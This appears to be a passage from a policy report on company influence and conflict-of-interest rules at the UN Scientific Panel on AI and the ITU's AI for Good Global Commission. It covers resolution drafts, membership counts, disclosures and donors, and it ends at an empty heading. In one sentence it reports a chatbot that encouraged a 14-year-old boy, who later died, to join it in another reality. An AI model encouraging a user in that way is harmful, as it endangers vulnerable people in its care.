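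CADE's summary does not mention disclosure, and neither does *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), CADE's list of the main changes in the next draft. The summaries therefore do not show whether the weaker wording of revision 2 dates from May or June.

Three clauses affect company members most, and they changed as follows in the other drafts.

| Text | Disclosure of conflicts | Limit on seats | Private donations |
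|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 19 March | Required, at nomination only | None | Welcome |
| Revision 2, 4 June | Encouraged, at nomination and afterwards | None | Welcome |
| Revision 3, 24 June | Required, at nomination and afterwards | Two per nationality | Welcome, but public |
| Revision 4, 17 July | Required, at nomination and afterwards | Two per affiliation | Welcome, but public |
| Resolution 79/325, 26 August | Required, at nomination and afterwards | Two per nationality or affiliation | Welcome, but public |

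Revision 2 of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* only "encourages" candidates to disclose their conflicts, so a candidate could have not disclosed her shares and remained eligible. The clause had otherwise become stronger, because it covered "all actual, potential and perceived conflicts of interest" and continued to apply after appointment, as the civil society groups had asked.

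The ambassadors wrote in the United Nations' *Letter from the Co-Facilitators* (2025) that they based this revision on states' edits and on "bridging proposals" where states disagreed. The broad but non-binding duty to disclose could well be such a compromise, though the letter does not discuss the clause.

Three weeks later the ambassadors reversed both choices in Revision 3 of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities*, which "requires" disclosure of "all conflicts of interest" but omits the words "actual, potential and perceived". Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) reported the stronger verb but not the missing adjectives.

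The adjectives make almost no difference for a current employee of an AI developer, who has an actual conflict from her first day on the panel because it assesses the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI in general. The adjectives matter more for people with weaker links to industry, such as a former engineer who has sold her shares, or a professor whose start-up works in a field the panel has not yet covered. The UN would have encouraged both to disclose those links under revision 2. They can argue under the final text that they have no conflict to disclose, although "all conflicts" and the reference to interests that "may affect" impartiality support a broader reading.

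Another change attracted less attention. The zero draft asked candidates to disclose their *interests*, whereas revision 2 and every later text ask for *conflicts* of interest. Readers of a full list of interests can judge which ones are serious, but a candidate who lists only conflicts has already made that judgment, and may honestly leave out a shareholding she thinks is too small to matter. The zero draft had a milder form of this problem, since it covered only interests that might affect impartiality. A standard form that asks about every shareholding, like those the WHO and the IPCC use, would largely solve it.

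The adopted text, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), keeps the substance of revision 3 in its second paragraph. It also requires candidates to commit to "scientific independence and integrity" in the panel's meetings, drafting and reviewing.

### How many seats one employer can hold

Revision 3 introduced a limit of two members per nationality. On its own, this rule would have let a single company employ all forty members, provided they came from at least twenty countries.

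Revision 4 of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* replaced the limit on members sharing a nationality with a limit on members sharing an affiliation. All forty members could then have come from one country, as long as they had enough different employers.

In *Letter from the Co-Facilitators*, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) put this version under a "silence procedure", in which a text counts as agreed unless a state objects before the deadline. They sent it on 17 July and gave governments until 1 p.m. the next day. *AI governance cooperation* (2025) lists a fifth revision dated 1 August among the negotiating documents, so at least one state presumably objected.

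The objection may not have been about the panel's members. Revision 4 called for states to negotiate a declaration on AI governance, while the final text called only for consultations on "common understandings". But the clause on members also changed. The resolution limits both nationality and affiliation, and it restores the "due consideration" for governments' nominees that revision 4 had removed. That phrase was important to developing countries. When the Assembly adopted the resolution, the Group of 77 listed "meaningful participation in nomination processes" among the priorities it had pursued for eight months.

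Twenty companies could fill all forty seats with two employees each without breaking the affiliation limit. Under the nationality limit, those forty people would have to come from at least twenty countries, which large technology companies could manage easily. All twenty companies could be American, because the rule covers members' nationalities, not where their employers are based.

It is quite possible that company employees could hold a sizable minority of the panel's seats, though an all-company panel is only a thought experiment. If five large developers each had two employees on the panel, those ten employees would hold a quarter of the seats, nearly twice the share that company members held on the Advisory Body.

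The word "affiliation" also needs a definition, which the resolution does not give. Google and its sister companies in the Alphabet group might count as one affiliation or several. A professor who works two days a week at Microsoft might count under her university, Microsoft or both.

Several other criteria make a panel full of company employees unlikely. The Secretary-General must recommend people for their outstanding expertise and interdisciplinary perspective, with a balance of regions and genders. He must also consider candidates from countries at different levels of technological development and pay attention to governments' nominees, many of whom will be academics. The attention to governments' nominees and the General Assembly's power to refuse the list are probably the best protections against company dominance. But none of the criteria refers to the sector a candidate works in.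 A Kenyan woman with a doctorate in economics would improve the panel's balance of regions, genders and disciplines whether she taught in Nairobi or worked for Google.

From revision 3 onwards, states did exclude one group by employer, barring employees of the UN system from the panel. Oweke explains that UN agencies compete for money and for responsibility over AI, and that governments wanted to stop them from steering the panel's work. An AI company has at least as much to gain from a favourable report. One argument for treating the two groups differently is that the panel can easily learn what UN staff know without giving them seats, while much of what company scientists know is hard to get any other way.

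### Donations from companies

The zero draft invited the private sector, along with governments, foundations and others, to support the panel through voluntary contributions. Revision 2 kept the invitation and suggested travel support for people from developing countries. Revision 3 added that contributions should be "made public in the interest of full transparency", and the final resolution kept that wording.

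In March, the Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries, asked for the funding arrangements to be fully transparent to all member states. The resolution goes further in one respect, because it makes contributions public. The drafts do not show whether the Group's request led to this change.

The panel may well need money from companies. The resolution requires the Secretary-General to provide staff support "within existing resources", so it creates the panel without a new budget. By paying for flights, a company could enable a scientist from a poor country to attend a meeting. That would improve the panel, but it would also give her a reason to feel grateful to a company whose products she is assessing.

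Publication lets outsiders see such a gift, but the resolution sets no maximum and does not stop AI developers from giving. It also leaves open whether the UN must publish the amounts, how soon it must do so, and whether a donor may choose which members or activities to support. The Advisory Body's final report named the body's donors without amounts, and a similar list might satisfy the new rule.

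The negotiators made donations public in the same revision in which they rewrote the disclosure clause, so they could have required publication of members' declarations too, but they did not. Privacy is a decent reason to treat the two differently, since a declaration may cover a member's savings or a spouse's job. The UN could still publish a summary that names the company and the type of interest but leaves out the amounts.

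### What governments argued about

Negotiators spent much of their effort on the panel's independence from governments. According to Oweke, who represented the developing countries in UN talks on AI, this was much more contentious than its independence from large technology companies, on which there was wide agreement.

The Group of 77 wanted a structure like the IPCC's, in which government delegates form a plenary and elect the leadership while independent scientists do the assessments. It "strongly" rejected the selection committee in the elements paper because it wanted states to choose the leaders. Countries of the global North opposed any means for governments to influence the panel. When the resolution passed, Denmark's representative stressed that the EU had consistently put the panel's scientific independence first, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on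 Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

Revision 1 of the draft included the plenary that developing countries wanted and the appointment committee that civil society groups liked. Revision 2 dropped both and gave the selection to the Secretary-General and the General Assembly. Global Partners Digital called this "a clear regression" in *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) and complained that the process had become more state-centred. It also reported that the Group of 77 and China could not support the draft. The General Assembly nevertheless adopted the final text without a vote.

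Because delegates agreed about technology companies, they may have left the disclosure clause weaker than it could have been. Delegates usually work out details when they disagree and need wording that both sides accept. Here everyone could support disclosure in general, and the Group of 77's public statements do not cover how it should work. Some governments may also have preferred a loose rule because they hoped to nominate people from their own national companies, though the published documents do not identify any such government.

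The loss of the plenary also affected who sets the panel's policy on conflicts of interest. Oweke points out that at the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity, a plenary of all member states decides the rules of procedure, including their policies on conflicts of interest. CADE's summary of revision 1 does not give the Plenary on AI that power, but it could have been a natural place to adopt such a policy. Without it, the task falls to the panel's own co-chairs and vice-chairs. Oweke says governments could not agree on fuller principles and settled for "a vague resolution out of political expediency".

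### What the resolution leaves out

A researcher who applies for the panel and owns shares in the AI developer she works for must disclose the conflict in her nomination. The Secretary-General draws up the list of recommended members, so his staff presumably read the disclosure, but the resolution does not assign anyone to review it or provide a test for when a conflict is too serious. It also does not require him to show the disclosures to the governments that vote on the list, so they could appoint her without knowing about the shares.

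A company employee on the panel may join the working group that writes about her employer's products, draft its text and review the result. The resolution has no rule on when she must step aside. Nothing obliges the UN to tell her colleagues or the public what she disclosed, so her colleagues may not know to treat her views with caution.

If the company gives a Panel member more shares the following year, she must disclose that too, "on an ongoing basis". She makes her first disclosure in her nomination, but the nomination is over by then, and the resolution does not name a person or office to receive the update.

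A panel member might also fail to report new shares. The resolution sets no penalty for this and no procedure for suspending or removing a member, who serves for three years. The General Assembly appoints the members and could perhaps remove one, but removal would be a clumsy response to a late form, and 193 governments would find it hard to keep politics out of the decision.

The UN's general rules for experts on mission probably apply to the panel. They could fill one of these gaps by requiring her to sell the shares or step aside, but they would not make her disclosures public.

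The resolution does not tell the panel to adopt a conflict-of-interest policy before beginning its assessments, or tell the Secretary-General to publish a summary of each declaration. General Assembly resolutions normally leave details for later, and a full policy would not have fitted into four pages, but one extra sentence could have added either requirement. Both were therefore left to the panel and UN staff to decide after the appointments. In July 2026, Tucker and colleagues still considered it unresolved how the panel secured and demonstrated its independence.

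## The UN Scientific Panel on AI in its first year

The resolution of August 2025 left the panel's forty members to decide how to handle their own conflicts of interest. The General Assembly appointed these experts in February 2026. They first met on 3 March, elected Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs, and published a Preliminary Report on 1 July. Four of the forty work mainly for large American technology companies. All forty had to disclose their conflicts of interest, but a week after the report came out, none of the disclosures was public yet.

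### How the UN chose forty people

The UN accepted applications from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and received more than 2,600, from over 140 countries. According to the Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact*, Guterres said that three UN bodies had reviewed the candidates: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO (the UN agency for education, science and culture) and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which Amandeep Gill runs. Guterres announced his list of 40 on 4 February, and their three-year term began on 12 February, according to IISD, a think tank on sustainable development.

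Those three bodies also supply staff for the panel's secretariat, which Gill's office coordinates. Oweke writes that governments did not want to give the secretariat to that office and hoped to draw on a wider group of UN agencies. The UN says in its FAQ that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that the UN does not review the findings, though UN officials helped decide who would write them.

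The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, objected to "the nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the panel. Her objection was fair, since the FAQ gives the criteria and the number of applicants but not how the reviewers ranked the applicants or how many names reached Guterres.

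A fuller record probably would not have changed the American vote, because Lovelace rejected any UN authority over AI. Desmarais reports in *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* that Lovelace told the UN to return to its "core missions", such as peace and human rights. Neither news report mentions a complaint about company employees. The United States did not support the panel even though four seats went to people from American companies.

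Ukraine abstained over what Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* describes as a potential conflict of interest involving an expert nominated by Russia. The Associated Press identifies him as Andrei Neznamov. Neznamov is a managing director at Sberbank, the state-controlled bank that develops the GigaChat models, and he chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics. Ukraine may have been objecting to his employer, his role in Russian policy, or his nomination by a country at war with it. Neither outlet connects the objection with Sberbank, so it would be wrong to count it as a complaint about a company member. Neither reports a response from the UN.

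### Four company members, or ten

The number of members with company ties depends on which ties count. The table uses the UN's short biographies and starts with the four people Oweke apparently had in mind.

| Kind of tie | Members | Running total | Share of the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main post at a large US technology company | Girmaw Abebe Tadesse (Microsoft), Joëlle Barral (Google DeepMind), Maximilian Nickel (Meta), Silvio Savarese (Salesforce) | 4 | 10% |
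| Senior post at another firm | Andrei Neznamov (Sberbank), Román Orús (Multiverse Computing), Awa Bousso Dramé (CoastGIS) | 7 | 18% |
| Academic who founded or co-founded a firm | Tuka Alhanai (Ghamut), Vukosi Marivate (Lelapa AI), Piotr Sankowski (MIM Solutions) | 10 | 25% |

The companies' share hardly changed, from 13 per cent on the Advisory Body to 15 per cent, or six members, on the panel. For a fair comparison with the Advisory Body figure, which included people from Sony and Hugging Face, the panel figure includes Neznamov and Orús, assuming that their company posts are their main jobs. Dramé might be a seventh company member, although her biography does not explain what CoastGIS sells. On the narrowest count, which leaves out all three, the panel's share is 10 per cent.

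The widest count includes people with very different interests. Marivate is a professor in Pretoria who co-founded a company that works on AI for Africans. He has little to gain from weak safety tests for the most advanced models, but his company might benefit if governments spent more on neglected languages, as the panel suggests. A stake in a small firm can also matter more to its founder than a few Microsoft shares matter to a Microsoft employee. The biographies do not list shareholdings. Jian Wang founded Alibaba's cloud business and now directs a Chinese research laboratory, and only a declaration of interests would show whether he still owns part of Alibaba.

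Even the four members from American companies are in different positions. Tadesse runs a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya that works with governments and non-profits. Savarese, Salesforce's chief scientist and a professor at Stanford, specialises in AI agents, which Salesforce sells. Nickel leads research at Meta on the "democratic governance of frontier AI", which is very close to what the panel assesses. He is probably among the best-informed members on that subject, but he also has one of the clearest conflicts of interest.

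The limits on nationality and affiliation did not restrict the companies. The four company employees count as Ethiopian, French, German and Italian, while both of the panel's Americans are academics. No company has more than one employee on the panel, and OpenAI and Anthropic have none. The only employers visibly at the limit of two per affiliation are ETH Zurich and Princeton, which each have two professors on the panel.

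### What happened to the disclosures

Governments soon asked about the gap they had left in the resolution. At a General Assembly briefing on 19 June, the EU's delegate asked how the panel managed conflicts of interest in practice, given that many members had ties to technology companies, AI laboratories or national research institutes. The delegate also called for safeguards to keep those employers out of the panel's internal deliberations. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, asked how the panel would avoid conflicts of interest.

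Ressa replied by listing ongoing disclosure, confidentiality arrangements, limited roles for support staff, and strict limits on who can attend meetings or see documents. She said that when members worry about undue influence, they raise it and are "very transparent about it among the panel" (United Nations, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026, automatic transcript).

This is somewhat better than the resolution guarantees. If members know about each other's interests, they can treat a Meta employee's views on open models with suitable caution. But neither Ressa nor the UN's FAQ mentions a standard form, a reviewer, a duty to step aside or any plan to publish the disclosures. In July, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the report came without declarations of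 members' interests. The public record therefore shows that members make disclosures, but not what they disclose, who reads it or what happens after that.

According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the panel's members are UN experts on mission, so the 2002 regulations bind them, and each has promised not to take outside instructions.

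The regulations bar members from having business interests that could benefit from their UN position. Read strictly, this rule most affects founders and executives, such as Orús, who helps to run Multiverse Computing, and Dramé, the chief executive of CoastGIS. The rule could also cover shares that the four employees of American companies own.

The rule would hardly ever apply to the panel if, as the UN might argue, a general report on AI does not benefit any particular firm. The report mentions the promise about instructions and otherwise notes only that the regulations cover conduct and accountability. It does not indicate whether anyone has had to sell shares or step aside.

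### Working without a rulebook

The panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs have to write its rules of procedure because there is no plenary of member states to set them. The UN General Assembly required one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country, and allowed up to three vice-chairs, but did not specify how to prepare a report or settle a disagreement.

The Preliminary Report cites the 2002 regulations but no rules of procedure specific to the panel. Bengio's remarks on 19 June give the best account of how the panel works.

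Members formed seven working groups on subjects such as the economy, security and human rights. They ranked the groups and joined those where they thought their expertise would be most useful. Each group had a volunteer facilitator, who kept it on schedule but had no extra say. Every member could read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings, and the whole panel met online every week. After an in-person meeting in Madrid in April, a smaller group with at least one volunteer from each working group handled urgent editorial decisions.

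Letting people choose by expertise makes sense when time is short, but it puts company members where their conflicts of interest are greatest, since people usually know most about what their employers do. The panel has published a list of its members but not the membership of its working groups or editorial group, so readers cannot tell whether Savarese helped write the passages on AI agents.

Open drafts are a decent safeguard against this. Aleksandra Korolova, who studies the effects of AI on society at Princeton, could read and challenge a passage that Nickel had drafted, whichever group she was in. But a member from Google can also read every draft, including ones that might affect Google's business, and only the confidentiality arrangements prevent her from telling her colleagues what the drafts say.

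It is also unclear how much help members get from their employers. Mila, Bengio's institute in Montréal, announced that several members of its community had contributed to the report, but the report's secretariat list includes only UN staff. Help from a research institute is harmless enough, but disclosing outside help would matter more if a company's staff had assisted one of its employees on the panel.

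### A month and a half of writing

Ressa said at the launch that the members had written the report in about a month and a half, according to a United Nations transcript. They met in person for three days and held more than 60 online meetings.

States had barred UN staff from becoming members of the panel, but three people from the United Nations University helped edit and draft the report, answering to the panel on content. The report also names nine rapporteurs from UN bodies, including the ITU and UNESCO, without explaining what they did.

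In their disclaimer, the members reused the Advisory Body's odd wording about broad agreement, but they improved on its process. Bengio said that each member could read the whole text at the end and either approve it or have a disagreement recorded in the report, and that no member could veto the majority's view. No member had a disagreement recorded.

Under this final check, a company employee could not have blocked the report, and a critic of companies who thought it badly compromised could have put that on record. But the check would not reveal a warning that members had weakened or dropped during the negotiations, before anyone was asked to sign. Ressa called the text "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because forty people who need to agree move towards the centre. She said the most contested findings needed the most evidence and the most negotiation.

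Some evidence indicates where the pressure for a milder text came from. Ressa described a debate between risks and opportunities in which members from developing countries argued strongly for looking for opportunities. At the same briefing, India's delegate asked the panel to give equal attention to benefits. Company members may have argued for the same thing, but neither co-chair said so. Ressa admitted feeling the pull of governments and of "a heavily industry-funded field", and said that the panel had "held the line", but she did not describe a particular incident.

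### Who paid

The panel thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund for their contributions, which could be in cash or in kind. The Fund also helped to pay for the Advisory Body. Spain had offered to host the first in-person meeting, so its contribution probably included the three days in Madrid.

No AI company appears on the list of donors, so donations are not a known route of company influence so far. The resolution does allow companies to donate, however. On 19 June, Bengio asked governments to pay for more in-person meetings. If they do not, a company's offer of money would be harder to refuse.

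Tucker and colleagues object that naming donors is not the same as managing their influence. The donor list gives no amounts or conditions and does not separate money from in-kind support. They also find it awkward that three rich governments and a fund "rooted in technology-sector wealth" are paying for a panel that warns about concentrated power. Their concern about the panel's dependence on a few donors is reasonable, but it is not much evidence about AI companies, since a fund whose money came from technology may well want to restrain them.

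### Evidence from developers

The panel says that developers largely design the methods for testing their own models, and that government experts mostly receive the data that developers choose to share. It concludes that without independent testing of the kind that medicines and aircraft undergo, assurances of safety depend largely on "developer goodwill".

It then relies a good deal on developers. It cites six documents, all from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, for the statement that leading companies hold back models above certain risk thresholds and that no outsider verifies those thresholds. This is reasonable because a company's policy is the best source for what the policy contains, though it would be a poor source for whether the company follows it.

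The box on Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find weaknesses in software, describes a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system and a 16-year-old one in the video software FFmpeg. It also gives the newest models' success rate on a test of hacking skill as 83.1 per cent. The panel cites Anthropic's own announcement for the project, and four of the five examples in the box have no reference.

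Still, some of this is easier to verify than an ordinary safety test, because once a company reports a flaw, the people who maintain the software can check whether it exists. In the remaining example, Mozilla reported that monthly security fixes for its Firefox browser rose from between 20 and 30 to 423. Outsiders have no similar way to check a developer's claim that it looked for dangerous behaviour in an unreleased model and found none.

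Tucker and colleagues extend their criticism to "developer-adjacent" evidence, such as benchmark scores and the estimate that the length of tasks AI agents can complete doubles every few months. This category is rather broad. The estimate comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and many of the panel's benchmark figures come from Epoch AI, a research group; neither sells models. The scores for one difficult exam come from Scale AI, which sells data services to developers and so has a more direct interest in their success. The panel could have marked these differences in its reference list, much as the Safety Report puts an asterisk beside work from industry, but it did not.

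Anthropic and OpenAI influenced the report's account of AI without having anyone on the panel, because they publish detailed material about systems that others cannot examine. A ban on company members would not have changed this. The short deadline probably increased their influence, since people with six weeks to write will use whatever is already available. At the launch, Bengio pointed to the need for more research outside the companies that build AI, and Ressa wanted independent evaluators to have access to real-world data. Both would help more than changing the panel's membership.

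The panel also mentions products made by its members' employers. In a box on open-source AI, it calls Meta's Llama models "powerful" and lists Google's Gemma and Sberbank's GigaChat among the notable releases, citing a Sberbank blog post for GigaChat. Nickel, Barral and Neznamov work for those three companies. But the panel also covers models from China, France and the United Arab Emirates, and warns that developers cannot take back an open model once people misuse it. Neznamov might have suggested GigaChat to promote his employer, or a colleague might have wanted to include more countries. The panel did not record who stepped aside from work on this box, so readers can only guess at the reason.

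### Criticism of companies in the report

Much of the report would be unwelcome to the companies that employ panel members. According to the panel, private firms produced 91 per cent of notable AI models in 2025, which leaves many decisions about training data, safeguards and release to those firms. Single suppliers hold 80 per cent or more of the world market at several steps in making advanced AI chips. The panel warns that this concentration lets firms charge high prices, and that it may lead to regulatory capture and weaken democratic accountability.

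Companies can easily accept general complaints about concentration, as the Advisory Body's report showed. The panel is more specific in some passages. It compares AI with medicines and aircraft to show what independent testing could look like, and writes that companies need legal incentives to build safer systems. This comes close to a policy recommendation, which the panel's mandate does not allow.

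The passages on social media are the best evidence that company members did not control the text. The panel writes that algorithms designed to keep people engaged amplify polarising content, and that governments should regulate the machinery of persuasion instead of individual posts. Nickel may have agreed with this or argued against it and lost, but Meta earns its money from such algorithms, and a panel it had captured would not have published the passage. Ressa, the co-chair, has spent years criticising social media companies, which may help explain the strong language. The sections on subjects she knows less well may still be gentler on companies.

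The report does spare companies in one respect. It describes a 14-year-old boy who died after a chatbot encouraged him to join it in another reality, but does not name the company behind the chatbot. It also does not name a platform that reportedly showed one presidential candidate's supporters more often than a rival's. Yet it names AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, as an example of what AI does for science. Legal caution is the most likely reason for the omissions, because families are suing over such deaths and the platform disputed the findings. The omissions still leave readers with less information about companies linked to possible harm than about useful products.

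### The critics' remedies and the panel's answers

Tucker and colleagues, who say that they do not doubt the members' integrity, propose five remedies:

- a published method for weighing evidence, choosing priorities and deciding when members disagree
- records of meetings, submitted evidence and responses to expert comments
- a clear account of competing scientific views, with a statement of how strong the evidence is for each
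- full declarations of interests for every member, details of all donations, and a standing committee on conflicts of interest with rules for stepping aside
- pooled funding instead of national donations for particular purposes, and a firm separation between the scientific work and the secretariat

They assign the first three to the panel and the other two to member states and the UN Secretariat.

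The declarations and the committee address company influence most directly, and they would take little work because the panel has only forty members. The panel should not have to wait for governments before publishing at least a summary of each member's interests, since the resolution does not forbid it. A committee would take longer to set up, but without one, readers of a published list would only learn of a conflict that nobody had dealt with.

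The case for publishing meeting records is more mixed. They would show whether members split by employer, which no other document can. But a scientist from a country with a harsh government might speak less freely if officials at home could read her remarks. Summaries of the arguments without names would protect her but hide any such split. Publishing each group's membership and successive drafts could be a better compromise.

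Two of their other criticisms are weaker. The panel's report includes widely different forecasts of AI's economic effects and a section on what science cannot yet answer, which count against their claim that the panel smoothed over disagreement. It does not, however, identify where the panel's own members disagreed. The report also has whole sections on neglected languages, disinformation, children's rights and unequal access, despite their complaint that it favours catastrophic risks over the everyday harms and inequalities of existing AI. They have a stronger case for asking the panel to explain how it ranked its topics, because the report's emphasis on advanced AI does match the research of some prominent members.

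Their own opinion piece discloses that Dignum sat on the body that recommended creating the panel, and it names the main sources of their research funding. The editors add that their publication, Tech Policy Press, has received money from the Omidyar Network. The piece therefore discloses more about its authors' interests than the Preliminary Report does about any panel member's.

Oweke worries more about how the panel makes its decisions than about declarations. He notes that some American companies with employees on the panel have been accused of suppressing unfavourable research by their staff. Serving in a personal capacity does not solve this problem, since a scientist who is not allowed to publish a finding at work can hardly bring it to the UN. Oweke wants the panel to be open about how it sets its procedures, to represent diverse views, and to adopt rigorous methods for selecting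 evidence and reviewing drafts. He thinks the panel's decisions before its first full report will determine whether governments come to rely on it.

The UN and the co-chairs had given most of their answers before Tucker and colleagues published on 8 July. In a press release a week earlier, the United Nations (2026) repeated Guterres's assurance that members were independent of any company. Ressa's list of safeguards is a better answer, because the UN could show that each one exists. Bengio also told the Assembly that the panel might set up a way to consult outside experts and stakeholders and that it expected to refine its processes.

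The full report is due in 2027, but the panel also plans shorter briefs on subjects such as the environment, child safety and whether existing AI rules work. Oweke points out that such briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than an annual report. But their narrow subjects make it easier for members to recuse themselves. An employee of Google, Meta or Microsoft could recuse themselves from a brief on data centres' energy and water use and still work on one about the courts. Each brief could end with a short note on who wrote it, who recused themselves and why.

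## The ITU's AI for Good Global Commission

The ITU, the UN agency for digital technologies, announced the AI for Good Global Commission on 2 July 2026 and hosted its first meeting in Geneva on 8 July. Paul Kagame, Rwanda's president, and Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, co-chair the commission. Companies hold 27 of its 44 seats. Executives sit on the commission because they lead companies, whereas members of the UN's Scientific Panel are supposed to set their employers' interests aside. The commission's founding document contains no rule on conflicts of interest.

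### Who has a seat

Salesforce's launch announcement, *Global leaders launch AI for Good Global Commission to expand access* (2026), names all 44 founding members. They include Andy Jassy of Amazon, Jack Clark of Anthropic, Aidan Gomez of Cohere, James Manyika of Google, Brad Smith of Microsoft and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The members divide by main post as follows.

| Main post | Seats | Share |
|---|---|---|
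| Companies, including investment firms | 27 | 61% |
| National governments | 8 | 18% |
| International organisations | 6 | 14% |
| Non-profits | 2 | 5% |
| Industry association (GSMA, for mobile operators) | 1 | 2% |
| Universities and trade unions | 0 | 0% |

Ten of the 27 companies clearly build or sell AI or the chips it runs on: the six above, Salesforce, Qualcomm, the Japanese developer Sakana AI, and FYI.AI, which the musician will.i.am founded. These ten make up 23 per cent of the commission, compared with 13 per cent on the Advisory Body and 15 per cent on the Scientific Panel. Many of the others mainly use AI, like the steelmaker ArcelorMittal and the drug company Pfizer, or run telephone networks, like Vodafone, so their interests can differ from those of AI developers.

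The commission's two non-profit members are Father Eric Salobir, a Dominican priest and former banker who runs the Human Technology Foundation, and Jesper Brodin, who chairs The B Team, a network of business leaders. Neither organization campaigns for users or workers. The commission plans to discuss whether workers are ready for AI, and its members include the head of Adecco, a staffing company, but nobody from a trade union.

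The eight governments are those of Estonia, Iceland, Kazakhstan, Namibia, Nigeria, Rwanda, Singapore and Togo. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) points out that the American and Chinese governments are absent, although American companies are heavily represented. None of the eight is therefore the home regulator of Amazon, Google or Microsoft, though Estonia helps make EU law. The United States has proposed barring the ITU from supporting work on AI governance, regulation and ethics, according to CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU "Artificial Intelligence" Resolution*.

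Manyika co-chaired the Advisory Body in a personal capacity, but the commission lists him by his company post, as it does the other executives, and does not claim that he serves as an individual. This is more honest than the earlier arrangement because readers no longer have to wonder whether he can separate his own views from Google's. ITU includes his earlier UN role among his credentials.

### Why the founders wanted executives

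At the launch, Kagame said that "neither public sector nor private sector alone" could deliver what the world expects, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). Benioff told Axios that the group would bring together people who build AI, deploy it, shape policy and represent communities (*UN launches "AI for Good" commission*).

A more practical reason to invite people this senior is that they can commit resources. A professor on the Scientific Panel can report that African researchers lack computing power, but Jassy can decide to supply some, and a president can help find land and electricity for a data centre. Munga (2026), in *Another Commission for Global AI Governance. How Can It Deliver for Africa?*, sees the large business membership as a chance to raise private money for AI in developing regions. Africa has less than 1 per cent of the world's data-centre capacity, and a proposed $60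 billion African AI fund has yet to start. Munga, a former adviser to Kenya's government, also notes that Africa has the largest group of policymakers on the commission.

Tomas Lamanauskas, the ITU's deputy head, gave what amounts to another reason at the summit. Stokel-Walker reports him saying that binding global rules are practically out of reach for now, which leaves national rules and the policies that companies apply to users everywhere. If he is right, a minister from Togo has good reason to want regular access to Microsoft's president, but the people subject to those company policies have equally good reason to want a seat on the commission.

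### What the commission does

The commission meets once a year at the ITU's AI for Good summit and issues "calls to action", which combine short statements of priorities with concrete initiatives, according to its *About Us* page. It draws on existing research rather than carrying out its own scientific assessment, and it cannot make rules.

The commission's work covers three areas: trust in AI, access to it, and its use on global problems such as disease and hunger. After the first meeting, commissioners called for urgent action on all three, according to ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026). The announcement mentioned no new project, funding or deadline from the commission, although Paul Kagame had said its decisions must lead to "tangible and practical outcomes". The commission has met only once, so it is too early to judge it. Axios expected the members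 to struggle to agree on concrete goals, and thought they might have most success in bringing AI to the 2.2 billion people still offline.

The members could do a lot of good and make a lot of money by widening access to AI. If the commission calls on governments to build AI infrastructure, Nvidia can sell the chips, Amazon, Google and Microsoft can rent out computing power, and Orange and MTN can sell the connections. A poor country might be better off with small models that run on ordinary phones, but most of these companies would earn less from that, so they have little reason to suggest it.

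The work on trust is more delicate because the commission wants to examine "the appropriate level and sources of intervention" for responsible AI, which means that executives will help advise on how strictly governments should regulate their companies. The AI for Good Global Commission's *Strategic Overview*, its founding document, also covers the concentration of computing power and data in few hands, and the effect of generative AI on young people's judgement and learning. Google and Microsoft would have little to gain from a strong statement on either subject, so it will be worth checking whether the calls to action include one.

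### The Broadband Commission as a model

The ITU copied the format from the Broadband Commission, which it founded with UNESCO in 2010. The ITU says that commission had more than 50 members, including chief executives and ministers. Kagame co-chaired it with Carlos Slim, a Mexican billionaire with large telecommunications holdings, so Benioff is not the first co-chair with a business stake in the subject.

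According to Munga, the Broadband Commission made more than seventy policy recommendations over fifteen years and helped start Giga, a project that connects schools to the internet. It ended in 2025 having missed several of its targets, including getting everyone online. Only 36 per cent of people in Africa use the internet.

Kagame says the Broadband Commission "actually delivered results", citing the rise in connectivity on every continent. But phones also became cheaper and operators were looking for new customers anyway, so nobody can tell how much of the rise came from the commission's work. Giga is better evidence of what such a body can achieve, because it is a specific project.

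The Broadband Commission's model also suits broadband better than AI. A telephone company earns more when more people connect, so the companies had a commercial reason to support the commission's main goal. AI companies have the same reason to support access to AI, but not trust, because a safety test that delays a product costs its developer money. Fifteen years of promoting broadband therefore provide little evidence of how executives will behave when the goal is expensive for them.

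### Missing terms and funding

The Strategic Overview names the co-chairs and lists the ITU's secretary-general, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, as permanent vice-chair and the ITU as secretariat. Neither it nor the website explains how the ITU chose the members, how long they serve or how they agree on a call to action. Telecompaper's *ITU formally launches 'AI for Good Global Commission'* reports that the co-chairs will serve "an initial term" without giving its length. It is also unclear whether Smith's support for a call to action commits Microsoft to anything. If it doesn't, the commission loses much of the advantage of having executives instead of scientists.

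The commission has not published who pays for its work, whereas donations to the Scientific Panel must be public. This matters because the ITU already depends on some commission members for other projects. Bogdan-Martin (2026) told the summit in *Together for AI for Good* that the ITU is training thousands of students and teachers in AI and robotics with Google and will.i.am. ITU staff who need Google for that programme might hesitate to put Google's market power on the commission's agenda. Nothing suggests that they have done so, but publishing the commission's funding would make this easier to check.

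### Would conflict-of-interest rules help?

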